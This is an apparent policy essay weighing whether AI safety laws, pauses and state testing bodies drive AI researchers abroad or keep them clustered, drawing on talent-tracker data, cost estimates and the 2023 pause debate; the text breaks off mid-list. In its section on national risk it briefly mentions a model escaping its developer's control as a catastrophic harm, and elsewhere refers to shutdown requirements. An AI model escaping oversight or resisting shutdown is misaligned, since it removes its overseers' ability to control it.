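# Do government AI safety regimes attract or drive away AI researchers, and what does that do to national risk?

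## What counts as a safety regime, as talent and as national risk

Governments have begun to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to make it safer, but many of the people who build it could do the same work in another country. Some critics of regulation expect it to push researchers and companies towards places with lighter rules. Other people expect them to stay, because they gain from being near one another. Still others think a government that takes safety seriously will attract people who want to work on it. The answer matters for national risk as well as jobs, because if dangerous work moves abroad, the country it left may be just as exposed to the results and have less say over them.

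People on all sides of this argument use "regulation", "talent" and "risk" loosely, and some of the disagreement comes from that.

### Three kinds of safety regime

A safety regime is the set of laws, agencies and public funding by which a government tries to make advanced AI safe. Its harshest tools are restrictive rules, such as licence requirements and pauses, which forbid, delay or set conditions on some AI research or training. These rules change what researchers may do in a given country, and they most affect those whose next experiment needs permission. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publicly advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank. California's legislature moved partway toward this with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.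 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the newer bills that CSIS compared in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes the shutdown requirement.

A duty to disclose or undergo an audit applies to the company and does not restrict its research agenda. California's SB 53, which replaced the vetoed bill, requires large developers to publish a safety framework setting out which dangers they test for and what they do about them, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

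The fines are small. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law caps them at $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have charged up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. University groups and young startups fall below that threshold. For researchers at large companies, the law will probably mean paperwork for colleagues and protection if they want to report a danger.

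State safety capacity consists of the public bodies, grants and computing resources that support AI testing and safety research. It prohibits nothing and attracts researchers as any other employer does, through pay, interesting work and access to the models. Its ability to attract them therefore depends on its budget, unlike the effect of a restrictive rule. Disclosure laws also require some of this capacity, because somebody has to read the filings. Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie authors, has since left Oxford for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

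### What is in force in December 2026

Most of the recent American law on frontier models (the most capable AI models) requires disclosure, and much of it has not yet taken effect. The Illinois and New York statutes both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Jurisdiction | In force in December 2026 | Kind |
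|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act: makers of the most capable models must assess, reduce and report risks; the Commission can order a model off the market | Disclosure, with a restrictive power in reserve |
| California | SB 53, since January 2026 | Disclosure |
| Illinois | Nothing yet; SB 315 starts in January 2027, its yearly outside audits in January 2028 | Disclosure and audit |
| New York | Registration portal and a state evaluation centre; the RAISE Act's duties start in January 2027 | State safety capacity, then disclosure |
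| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute; no statute on frontier models | State safety capacity |
| US federal government | A small testing centre and a voluntary accord; no comprehensive statute | State safety capacity |
| China | Measures of 2023: security assessment and algorithm filing for many AI services open to the public | Restrictive rule, on release |

The entries for the EU, the UK and China are current as of mid-2026. According to CSIS, the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

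No law in the table forbids training a model or requires a licence to train one. China's measures govern services offered to the public and exempt research that stays in the laboratory. This limits what we can learn about migration from the present laws. If nobody leaves California over SB 53, that is weak evidence about how researchers would respond to a pause.

Stricter proposals have also tended to fail or be narrowed before taking effect. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed while those close to existing company practice passed. In May 2026, Colorado rewrote its broader 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

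The American entries could change soon. On October 4, President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI) and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology. Its head, Jay Clayton, is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that on November 18 California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and ways for the state to act in an emergency.

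The main bill in Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November, is the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a redraft that would override only weaker state laws and would add audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam) mentions proposals in other bills that go further, calling for evaluation before release and for mechanisms to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. These would be restrictive rules in the full sense, but none of the bills has passed.

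For now the federal government relies on promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the White House announced that the signatories of its September accord would each hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and aim to have a board committee review compliance by January 31. The government's testing centre, now called CAISSI, has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its research. New York State's new centre at Binghamton University starts with $55 million in donations and capital. If funding were the only consideration, a researcher who wanted to test frontier models for a public employer would choose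 London or even Binghamton over Washington.

### Which people, and which ways of moving

Capability research mainly expands what AI systems can do. Safety research mainly makes them more reliable, controllable or better understood. One person can do both, so the labels fit projects better than people, but the distinction matters here because restrictive rules affect capability research, while public money for safety funds safety research. Engineers build and run the systems on which models train, and they depend more than either group of researchers on an employer with large amounts of hardware. Founders are few but have a disproportionate effect, because they decide where their later employees will work.

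No public count of AI talent separates all these groups. The best-known one, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by the think tank MacroPolo, covers people whose papers appeared at NeurIPS, a selective research conference. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes how MacroPolo drew 186 papers at random from the 2022 conference, traced their 867 authors through public profiles, and used the country of each author's first degree as a stand-in for origin. The margin of error is 7 percent. This method misses most engineers and anyone whose employer keeps results secret, and it does not identify who works on safety.

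A country can lose such people even if they don't emigrate, but emigration is the most familiar kind of loss and the easiest to count. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up on the 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in the tracker's first sample, from 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

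Decisions not to immigrate are harder to track than departures, because people who never arrive don't appear in the country's records. A Hoover Institution paper, summarised in Semafor's *Reports: US losing edge in AI talent pool* (2025), found that more than half of the researchers named on papers by the Chinese company DeepSeek had never left China for study or work. Together with the 87 who stayed, this suggests that a study of departures alone would miss much of what has changed.

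Researchers may also stay in their home country and work for a foreign employer, either remotely or in its local office. MacroPolo records both where each person works and where their employer has its headquarters, so a Tencent researcher in the United States counts as working there for a Chinese company. A company may also keep its current employees where they are but open its next office abroad, which moves future jobs without anyone emigrating. A safety rule could produce any of these responses, and some may add to a country's talent while others reduce it.

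### Where researchers and companies are now

The newest shares that can be traced to the tracker's makers are four years old. Sheehan, who co-wrote the first edition, gives them with Zhuang in their article:

| Place of work of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 59% | 42% |
| China | 11% | 28% |

The United States was still the leading destination for AI researchers in 2022, and its lead was larger among those who wrote the top 2 percent of papers. It also had 60 percent of the leading institutions. Researchers had become less mobile, with 42 percent working outside their home country, down from 55 percent in 2019.

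A country's share of AI researchers can fall while its number of researchers grows. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022. If the number of authors grew at least as fast as the number of papers, the number of American authors rose by about a third or more while their share fell by 17 points.

The newer figures in circulation are not reliable enough to use. A web page headed *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, marked "Version 3.0" and without named authors, puts the share of China-educated researchers who were working in China in 2019 at 16 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang, working from the original data, give 37 percent. The Indian Express repeated the page's numbers and attributed them to MacroPolo, which explains why press accounts disagree.

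All of this data was gathered for other purposes and records where researchers are located. The 2019 and 2022 samples predate both the AI Act and SB 53, and the follow-up of the 100 researchers appeared a month before SB 53 took effect, so none of it can show how researchers respond to a safety regime.

Frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, are more geographically concentrated than AI researchers. The companies at the White House meeting on December 3 were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. All are American, and all but SpaceX have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, the field's largest cluster of researchers, companies and investors. Their main rivals, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are in China. Google DeepMind is based in London, and Semafor, drawing on the data company Zeki, credited its presence with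 helping to make the city a centre for AI safety. This leaves open how much the British government's own institute has contributed.

American laboratories rely heavily on researchers from abroad. In 2019, 31 percent of authors working at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China. Rules that sort people by nationality could therefore matter more to these laboratories than SB 53 does. On June 12, 2026, the federal government issued an export-control directive that barred people who are not US citizens from Mythos and Fable, two powerful models made by Anthropic. CSIS's account ends that month, and the table of laws above omits the directive. It was still a restrictive rule, and it could affect foreign safety researchers as easily as foreign competitors.

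### National risk

National risk is the expected harm to one country from AI, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. It has three components.

Harm from systems built at home is the national risk that domestic law can address most directly. The American state laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for instance because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

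Systems built abroad can cause the same kinds of harm as systems built at home. A country's rules bind a foreign company that wants to sell to its residents, but they do little to constrain a foreign army or a model that anyone can download.

Loss of relative position is what a country forgoes when rivals pull ahead, even if no accident occurs, such as income, military advantage and influence over how others use the technology. It excludes the damage from a cyberattack that a rival carries out with its own AI, which is counted as harm from abroad to avoid double counting. Much of the American dispute over regulation is about which component of national risk should weigh most. The state laws address catastrophic harm, whereas CSIS describes a federal policy built around prevailing over China.

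The career of Yang Zhilin shows how one researcher's move can raise some components of national risk and lower others. He took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China, and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which has since raised more than a billion dollars. Sheehan and Zhuang do not connect his return with any safety rule, so the case only illustrates how to count the effects of a move. For the United States, the expected harm from systems built at home fell a little, since the country has one fewer company training powerful models. The expected harm from systems built abroad rose, because many American startups now build on Moonshot's Kimi models, and a flaw in them would reach American users although no American regulator supervised the training. The country's relative position worsened, but by less than the full value of the company, because those startups gained a cheap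 and capable model. Whether his departure made Americans safer depends on the sizes of these effects and on what he would have built had he stayed.

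## The case that safety rules drive researchers away

Critics of safety rules expect them to make departures like Yang Zhilin's more common. Their argument has four premises:

1. Safety rules impose a burden on AI research.
2. Researchers and companies can avoid that burden by moving, or by working from home for a foreign employer.
3. Other governments will welcome them.
4. The work will continue there with less care.

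If all of this is true, the country loses some of its researchers while the work it feared continues out of its reach. Losing even a handful of founders would be enough to matter. But the argument depends on every premise, because few researchers would leave over a trivial burden even if other countries welcomed them, and none could escape a heavy one if they had nowhere to go.

The evidence on both sides consists mostly of cost estimates, lobbying and analogies with other industries. Almost none of it is based on counts of people who moved because of an AI safety rule.

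### Where the burden comes from

The most visible burden is the direct cost to companies of paying people to test models, write reports and deal with the regulator. This affects researchers only indirectly, if it leaves less money for their own projects.

Delay affects researchers more, because they want others to see and use their work while it is still new. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article that argues against sacrificing safety rules for speed, gives an example from China. Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot waited roughly six months for the security assessment that the 2023 rules require. According to Abiri, advocates of deregulation say AI capabilities double every six months, and by that figure Baidu waited through a full doubling. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks. Baidu's researchers could also keep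 working while they waited, because the rules cover only release. They would not have that option if they needed a licence to train models.

Uncertainty about future rules matters most to people choosing where to spend the next ten years. OpenAI (2025), advising the White House on its AI Action Plan, counted 781 AI-related bills in American states by early March and complained of the "regulatory uncertainty" that some state liability rules create. This uncertainty especially affects founders, who pick a location before they have staff or offices to keep them there. But a government can't remove it by declining to legislate, because it might still overreact after an accident. A modest law passed beforehand could make both the accident and the overreaction less likely.

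The last source of burden is a limit on what people may study, which only restrictive rules impose. A company can hire more lawyers to deal with a disclosure law. But if a pause forbids training models above a certain size, no salary will make up for it to a researcher who only wants to train larger models, because that job no longer exists in that country.

### How large the burden is

Scott Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimated the cost of light rules such as SB 53. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already test published models for dangerous abilities, have yearly budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that testing would cost a large company $25 million because its salaries are higher. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most a thousandth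 to that cost.

Alexander then asked some people who work at AI companies whether this seemed right. They said most of the expense would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, the requirements he expected next. He estimated that America has ten times as much computing power as China, so with a 2 percent burden, an American company could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best.

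One percent of a $25 billion training run is $250 million, which would pay for a foreign office. Still, a company seems unlikely to move its research to save that much, especially since moving wouldn't exempt it from rules that also cover foreign companies selling to the country's residents. The weak point in the estimate is the tenfold adjustment, which relies on informal conversations with unnamed staff.

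Rohit Krishnan disputes that point in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agrees with most of Alexander's individual claims but thinks the cost of tests can't be separated from their effect on everyone else in the company. People have to wait for one another, explain themselves and change plans, which he calls "coordination friction". His example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent. Krishnan says the strain they put on the business is far greater than that. He also expects rules to accumulate, as they did in banking after 2008 and aviation after 2001.

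Krishnan is probably right that friction exceeds the cost of the tests, but Alexander's figure already assumes that it is nine times as large. Krishnan gives no measurement showing that the true factor is much larger, and he concedes that Facebook presumably finds its lawyers worth the trouble. Even a 10 percent burden would leave the United States with about a ninefold advantage in Alexander's example. Krishnan's better point is that money and chips can't always make up for lost time. If AI systems soon begin to improve themselves, a delay of a few months could matter more than Alexander's entire sum. Krishnan's worry that rules will accumulate also has some support, since Illinois has now adopted the outside audits that Alexander expected.

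This dispute concerns light rules and the race with China, and it is relevant to migration only because it addresses how large a burden the rules impose. Neither man's figures apply to a pause, which prevents a training run rather than adding a percentage to its cost.

Abiri attacks the premise of a large burden more broadly. The article's target is the belief that stripping away oversight yields a meaningful gain in speed, which Abiri somewhat confusingly calls the "Low Drag Assumption". The evidence comes mainly from other industries:

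- Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. It cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent, and participating firms raised 15 percent more funding.
- The median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process and gave the regulator more resources.
- A meta-analysis of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation.

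The sandbox and the drug reviews show that a well-run regulator causes less delay than a badly run one, but not that either is faster than no review, which is the comparison a researcher makes when considering a country without rules. The environmental cases come closer to showing an advantage over having no rules, because some of those rules created demand for new products. California's mandate for electric vehicles gave engineers a reason to work on batteries. An audit requirement could do something similar for people who build tests of AI systems, but it's hard to see how a pause could do so for people who train them.

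Some of Abiri's evidence about AI is weaker than it first appears. In one survey, 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. IBM reported that common data standards cut its processing times by more than half, but it adopted them under its own programme, with no law involved.

Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules cause harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs. AI rules could do similar harm, although SB 53 largely spares small developers. On the whole, Abiri argues well against the claim that any oversight cripples an industry, but the argument doesn't cover rules that forbid the research itself.

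### What companies have told governments

Companies have warned that they might relocate, but they rarely name safety rules as the cause in their submissions to governments. If safety rules were about to drive them abroad, they would probably tell governments so.

In its letter to the White House, OpenAI listed "regulatory arbitrage" among China's strategic advantages. It complained that American states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, which benefits the Chinese companies. Abiri cites the same page as a warning that arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. The brain-drain argument needs that claim, but it isn't in the passage, which doesn't describe anyone moving. OpenAI also asked for relief from state rules on the security of frontier models, and gave as its example SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six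 months earlier. TechTarget reported that Google wanted federal law to override what it called a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI did make an explicit prediction to the British government about researchers, but it was about the effect of copyright rules. The government had proposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, and OpenAI wanted an exception with no opt-out. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI argued that talent gathers where companies train their models and that under the opt-out plan AI researchers "will likely flow from the UK into other countries". It also expected that lawyers would have to review the data again for each new training run, which would raise costs and slow updates.

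Nobody can check this prediction, because the government didn't adopt the plan. According to the UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*, most respondents rejected it, and ministers will not change the law until they are confident of the results. The current law, which has no clear exception for commercial AI training, provides some evidence. Onward's *Permission to learn*, a think-tank paper arguing for such an exception, claims that major developers, including British ones, already train their models abroad for this reason. If so, companies do move work to avoid a rule. But a company can train a model in a foreign data centre while the people who designed it stay in London. OpenAI itself chose the UK for its first international office in 2023, under the same copyright law, partly to hire British researchers and engineers. It says its research and engineering staff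 there is still small.

Anthropic (2025) gave the most direct warning about relocation, telling the White House that American developers "may be forced to relocate operations overseas" and that some authoritarian governments were already courting them with abundant, cheap energy. It wanted the United States to build 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and said companies that moved model development to authoritarian countries would risk theft and poor security. In the same letter, it asked for more government testing of AI models and said developers should have to test their own systems if evidence showed critical risks to national security. Anthropic's later *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* repeated the relocation warning and called for transparency standards.

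This supports parts of the brain-drain argument. Anthropic evidently thinks that companies can move, that foreign governments want them and that the work would be less secure abroad, but it doesn't think safety rules would make them go. All of these companies were also asking for something, and a company that wants cheaper power or fewer rules has a reason to mention relocation even if it would never leave. The same caution applies to the 43 percent of founders who told the British industry group Tech Nation that they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Abiri traces their complaints to shortages of capital and skilled staff.

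### Belrose's prediction and the selection effect

The fullest prediction about migration comes from Nora Belrose's essay against an AI pause, written for an online debate in 2023. Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of that debate, reprints her list of likely consequences. Belrose distinguished the pause advocates would choose from the one governments might actually adopt. She thought a worldwide ban very unlikely because every country would gain so much by refusing to join or by cheating. She therefore asked what would happen if one or more Western countries paused and the rest carried on.

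She predicted that some developers would stay and break the law, setting up illegal laboratories and using training hardware in other countries to escape detection, presumably with less concern for safety than legal laboratories. The least safety-conscious researchers would go to work for laboratories in countries without a pause, and remote work might let them do so without leaving home. The governments of those countries would promote AI investment to get ahead while they could. Companies that stayed within the law would look for loopholes, for instance by building a model smaller than the legal limit that used its size more efficiently.

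Belrose also thought these responses would make the pause hard to end safely. As other countries caught up, political pressure would build to lift it quickly. Computer hardware would have improved during the pause, so developers could suddenly train much more powerful models. She considered such jumps especially dangerous because they leave little time to find and fix mistakes.

She admitted that parts of this picture were probably wrong. She based her prediction of a brain drain on how people and governments have behaved in the past, and offered no survey or migration data to support it. She was also predicting the effects of a pause. In the discussion that followed her essay, she welcomed rules based on testing models for dangerous capabilities, so citing her against a disclosure law such as SB 53 takes her argument further than she did.

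With the phrase "least safety-conscious," she also makes a claim about who leaves. This selection effect can matter as much as the number of departures. Suppose a country has 100 frontier researchers, half of them cautious, and a pause drives 20 away. If they left at random, about 10 would go from each group and the balance at home would stay the same. If 16 of the 20 came from the less cautious group, 46 of the remaining 80 would be cautious, or 58 percent, and foreign laboratories would have gained 16 incautious researchers and 4 cautious ones. The country's own laboratories would look safer on average although nobody had changed their mind, and a survey taken only at home would make the pause look like a success.

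People who think the danger is exaggerated will see a pause as pure loss, while those who fear the technology may accept or even welcome it, so the first group has more reason to leave. But Belrose also expected governments to require approval for safety research, in case it made AI more capable, and she argued that a pause would leave safety researchers testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. If she's right, some of the most safety-conscious people would have a reason to leave too. The selection effect should therefore be strongest under a pause that exempts safety experiments and weaker under one that restricts everybody.

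Researchers who move abroad could work less carefully even if they are as cautious as those who stay. A cautious researcher who joins a laboratory with no duty to test its models may find that nobody there has the time or authority to test them. The move could also make their work more careful, since some companies have strict rules of their own.

Krishnan suggests that light rules would also select among researchers, but more mildly. He doubts that more compliance work would attract the brilliant 22-year-olds AI companies want to hire. A reader who knows many strong AI researchers replied beneath his essay that nearly all of them want to build very capable AI, but with some care. The reader said many had joined Anthropic, including people who had never paid attention to the AI safety community, and doubted that a company with no interest in safety would have any advantage in hiring. Both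 remarks are anecdotal, and the reader admitted that their friends are a biased sample. Still, if the reader's description is even roughly accurate, the group Belrose worried about is small among the best researchers, and paperwork alone won't make it much larger.

### Whether a pause would leave anywhere to go

Gideon Futerman objected that Belrose's predictions don't fit together. Companies could relocate easily only if governments regarded AI as important but fairly ordinary, like most industries. Belrose also thought countries might risk war over a breach of the pause, which would require them to see AI as a threat to their survival. A government is unlikely to hold both views at once. If the United States or China treated the pause as a matter of national security, it would put economic and diplomatic pressure on other countries long before it considered force, and countries under its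 influence would probably give in.

Futerman allowed that countries might see AI differently, but thought views about it tend to spread, particularly when powerful states hold them. Only countries that valued AI enough to accept a serious conflict would still be willing to host the research. On this view, an American pause might drive few researchers to London or Dubai, because those places would be under pressure to join it. That might leave China as the main alternative. Fewer researchers would probably move there, which weakens the prediction of a large brain drain, but each one who did would be a greater loss to the United States.

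The American government showed with its June directive on Anthropic's models that it can treat AI as a security matter at short notice. But other countries increasingly want to control their own AI, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026), so the pressure Futerman expects would probably meet some resistance. His objection doesn't apply to light rules, since no country would threaten its allies over a reporting requirement.

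David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, answered a different part of Belrose's case. *Pause For Thought* describes his proposal as a national pause lasting only until the country had set up an agency to examine frontier models, somewhat as the Food and Drug Administration examines medicines. The agency would let small models and routine uses through quickly. The country would restrict chip exports, or take other hostile measures, only against governments that neither cooperated with its regulators nor set up their own. The pause would then be a step towards common rules, and the refuge Belrose expected would shrink as other countries adopted them. Alexander also notes that Pause AI, the most extreme campaign group he discusses, primarily wants an international pause under a treaty that includes China.

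Manheim thought such agreements usually do some good even when they fall short, and pointed to the bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Belrose thought most of them fail. He did leave the debate persuaded that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued before. Foreign laboratories could also recruit researchers between the first country's pause and the adoption of rules elsewhere.

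Chip restrictions may do more than the prospect of a treaty to discourage people from leaving in that period. A researcher who emigrates to train larger models gains little by moving to a country that can't buy the hardware. The restrictions would work less well against China, which Futerman's argument leaves as the most likely destination. Alexander reports that Chinese companies train mainly on American chips that they stockpiled or smuggled in, and that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in making its own.

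## The case that network effects keep researchers and companies where they are

A researcher who moved to a country with lighter rules and enough chips would leave behind her colleagues, most of her possible employers and most of the investors who understand her work. Researchers and companies gain from being where many others in the field already are, which economists call a network effect. People who expect AI talent to stay put think this gain outweighs the burden of any moderate rule.

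Nearly all the evidence for this view is by analogy. It concerns inventors, offices and investment rather than responses to AI safety rules. California's experience under SB 53 is a partial exception, but the law requires very little.

### Why AI companies cluster

A shared pool of workers helps both employers and researchers. A company can hire experienced people quickly, and a researcher whose employer fails can find another job without moving her family. Nearby employers also bid against one another, which gives researchers much more bargaining power than they would have in a city with only one AI laboratory. In February 2026 OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London, while Google DeepMind had about 2,000 staff in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, acknowledged that the company had hired from DeepMind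 and promised pay "very competitive with what Google DeepMind is offering".

Having many employers nearby matters more in AI than in most work because the leading employers change more often. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of about 535 million employment records to trace people in AI jobs as they moved between companies from 2010 to 2022. In the United States, 73 percent of the companies in the 10 percent most central to these moves were still in that group a year later, compared with 91 percent for other kinds of work. The study counts any job whose title or description uses AI terms, including jobs at Walmart and General Motors, so it covers a much wider group than frontier researchers.

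Specialised suppliers and investors also gather near their customers, and customers sometimes move to be near them. Several clients of Together AI, which provides computing for AI models, have moved next door to its San Francisco office, according to Newsbomb's *Η Silicon Valley… αλλάζει*, a Greek account of a Business Insider report. Together AI's chief executive said that the company and its clients solve problems together and that this is much easier in person. The main attraction for founders is funding. TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026) counts 92 Bay Area companies that closed rounds above $100 million in one year.

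Knowledge is the hardest benefit to observe. AI companies keep many of their results secret and failed experiments are rarely published, but the people who ran them remember why they failed. They take that knowledge with them when they change jobs, and probably share some of it in casual conversation. As indirect evidence, Li and colleagues found that a company that moved one standard deviation closer to the centre of the hiring network was worth about 2.3 percent more the following year, after they adjusted for its workforce size and assets. Knowledge brought in by new staff could explain this, but so could investors and job-seekers both spotting a promising company early.

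### What a cluster is worth to a researcher

The best measurements come from patents. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 US inventors over time. The ten largest clusters held 69 percent of the country's inventors in computer science, 77 percent in semiconductors and 59 percent in biology. When inventors moved to a city with a large cluster in their field, they produced more and better patents.

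Ambitious people may move just as their careers are taking off, which would make the cluster look more useful than it is. Moretti's 2019 working paper on the same question therefore compares each inventor's output before and after the move, and it reports no sign that output was already rising. It estimates that inventors produce roughly 0.066 percent more patents for every 1 percent increase in the size of the cluster, so doubling the cluster would raise an inventor's output by a little under 5 percent. If the same relation held for very large changes, an inventor who moved from a place with 80 percent of a field to one with 20 percent would produce about 9 percent fewer patents.

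That penalty is smaller than talk of superclusters might suggest, but the working paper reports a larger one in a cluster that collapsed. Kodak, the photography company based in Rochester, New York, shrank rapidly after 1996 as digital cameras spread, and the city's high-tech cluster lost about half its inventors. Rochester inventors who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography became about 21 percent less productive relative to inventors in other cities, while the paper's general estimate implies a fall of 4 to 5 percent. A collapsing cluster may do more harm than a small but stable one, or Rochester may have been declining in other ways that also hurt its inventors.

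The data end in 2007, and none of these inventors trained a large language model. Patents also don't measure the pay, job security and access to computing that a researcher gets from a cluster. I know of no study that adds up these benefits for AI researchers, so the total could be well above 9 percent.

### Where the AI clusters are now

For AI itself, the available data show where companies are, but not the value of being there. The Bay Area's lead depends heavily on the measure used. *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* (Jain, 2026) adds up the value of 97 generative-AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. *AI Is Rewiring the Office-Leasing Playbook* (Masiello, 2026) covers the office space that AI companies are seeking, and Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) covers job advertisements.

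| Measure | Bay Area share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Value of generative-AI unicorns, end of 2025 | 91% of the world | Jain |
| Investment in AI companies, 2025 | About 60% of the world | TechBriefly |
| Office space sought by AI companies, 2026 | 55% of the markets tracked | Masiello |
| AI-related job postings | 13% of the United States | Brookings |

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the 91 percent. That figure assigns each company's whole value to one city, so OpenAI's London researchers count towards San Francisco. It also omits publicly traded companies, including Google, which owns DeepMind. The job postings data is too broad, since it includes work at companies that only use AI. The higher figures are the better guide for a frontier company choosing where to train models, although they measure money more than people.

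The Bay Area's lead may be growing. The Real Deal's *Bay Area captures 52% of global AI funding* (2025) gives a lower share for 2024, but it uses a different data provider, so part of the rise to 60 percent could come from differences in how the two providers count. Masiello reports that AI companies' demand for offices rose 85 percent in a year nationally and 179 percent in the largest hubs. He co-founded VTS, a company that serves the office-leasing business, so he has some interest in a boom. He also sees early signs that demand is spreading, with Seattle up 390 percent.

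Anthropic's growth is the closest thing here to evidence about a safety regime. According to *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026), the company grew from 940 staff at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 by late September 2026, nine months after SB 53 took effect. It has taken a 13-year lease on a San Francisco tower and will move in during 2027. Not all of those staff work in California. Anthropic had also asked for transparency rules, so it was never likely to leave because of them. Still, it would probably have wanted a shorter lease if it had expected the state's rules to become intolerable.

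Other technology companies have found San Francisco easier to leave. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco, AI capital of the world, is an economic laggard* reports that some have moved out to cut costs and that employment in computer systems design in the area has fallen 13 percent from its 2022 peak. AI companies put up with the same costs, partly because they have more money and partly because they would lose more by leaving.

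London's AI cluster has attracted companies from abroad. DeepMind moved to the King's Cross district in 2016 and AI startups followed, according to Сизов (2026), in *Один з провідних світових ШІ центрів виник в Лондоні*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI and Meta are now in the district, and Anthropic is nearby. One investment firm reportedly won a deal by promising the founder an office there, though the firm would not confirm this. OpenAI has its European headquarters in Dublin but put its main overseas research hub in London, citing talent and universities, according to Telegraph India's *London to become OpenAI's biggest research hub outside United States*.

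Britain has no statute on frontier models, so London's example doesn't show whether researchers would have kept the city attractive under strict rules. It does matter to the American case, because a company with a working laboratory in London has already paid part of the cost of moving there.

### Whether a crushed cluster reappears elsewhere

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies held back from developing, argued in a 2023 essay that when regulation crushes an industry cluster, the industry typically doesn't start again in another country. Most innovation in an industry happens in one city or a few, and such places are hard to build and maintain because they need wealth, educated people, the rule of law, available capital, a prospect of profit and a culture that encourages new ideas. Few countries have all of these, and Heninger thinks countries that flout international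 rules usually don't attract innovators.

He also distinguishes inventing a technology from copying it, since a country that can copy a proven design can't necessarily produce the next one. If he's right, the brain-drain argument overlooks the researchers and investors who respond to a strict rule by switching to another industry. They would leave AI without a rival gaining them.

One of Heninger's examples is Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm, which produced the transistor, information theory and the Unix operating system. After an antitrust case broke up the parent company in the early 1980s, the research community fragmented. Heninger thinks it plausible that some technologies never appeared as a result. Nobody can check this, and the government was not restricting research. Most of his other examples come from nuclear power and other restricted fields. He acknowledges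 that most of the historical evidence concerns global pauses, which would have left researchers few places to go, so it is weaker evidence about a rule that one country adopts alone.

Heninger lists three ways in which AI may differ from these technologies, and the list is a fair guide to where his argument could fail:

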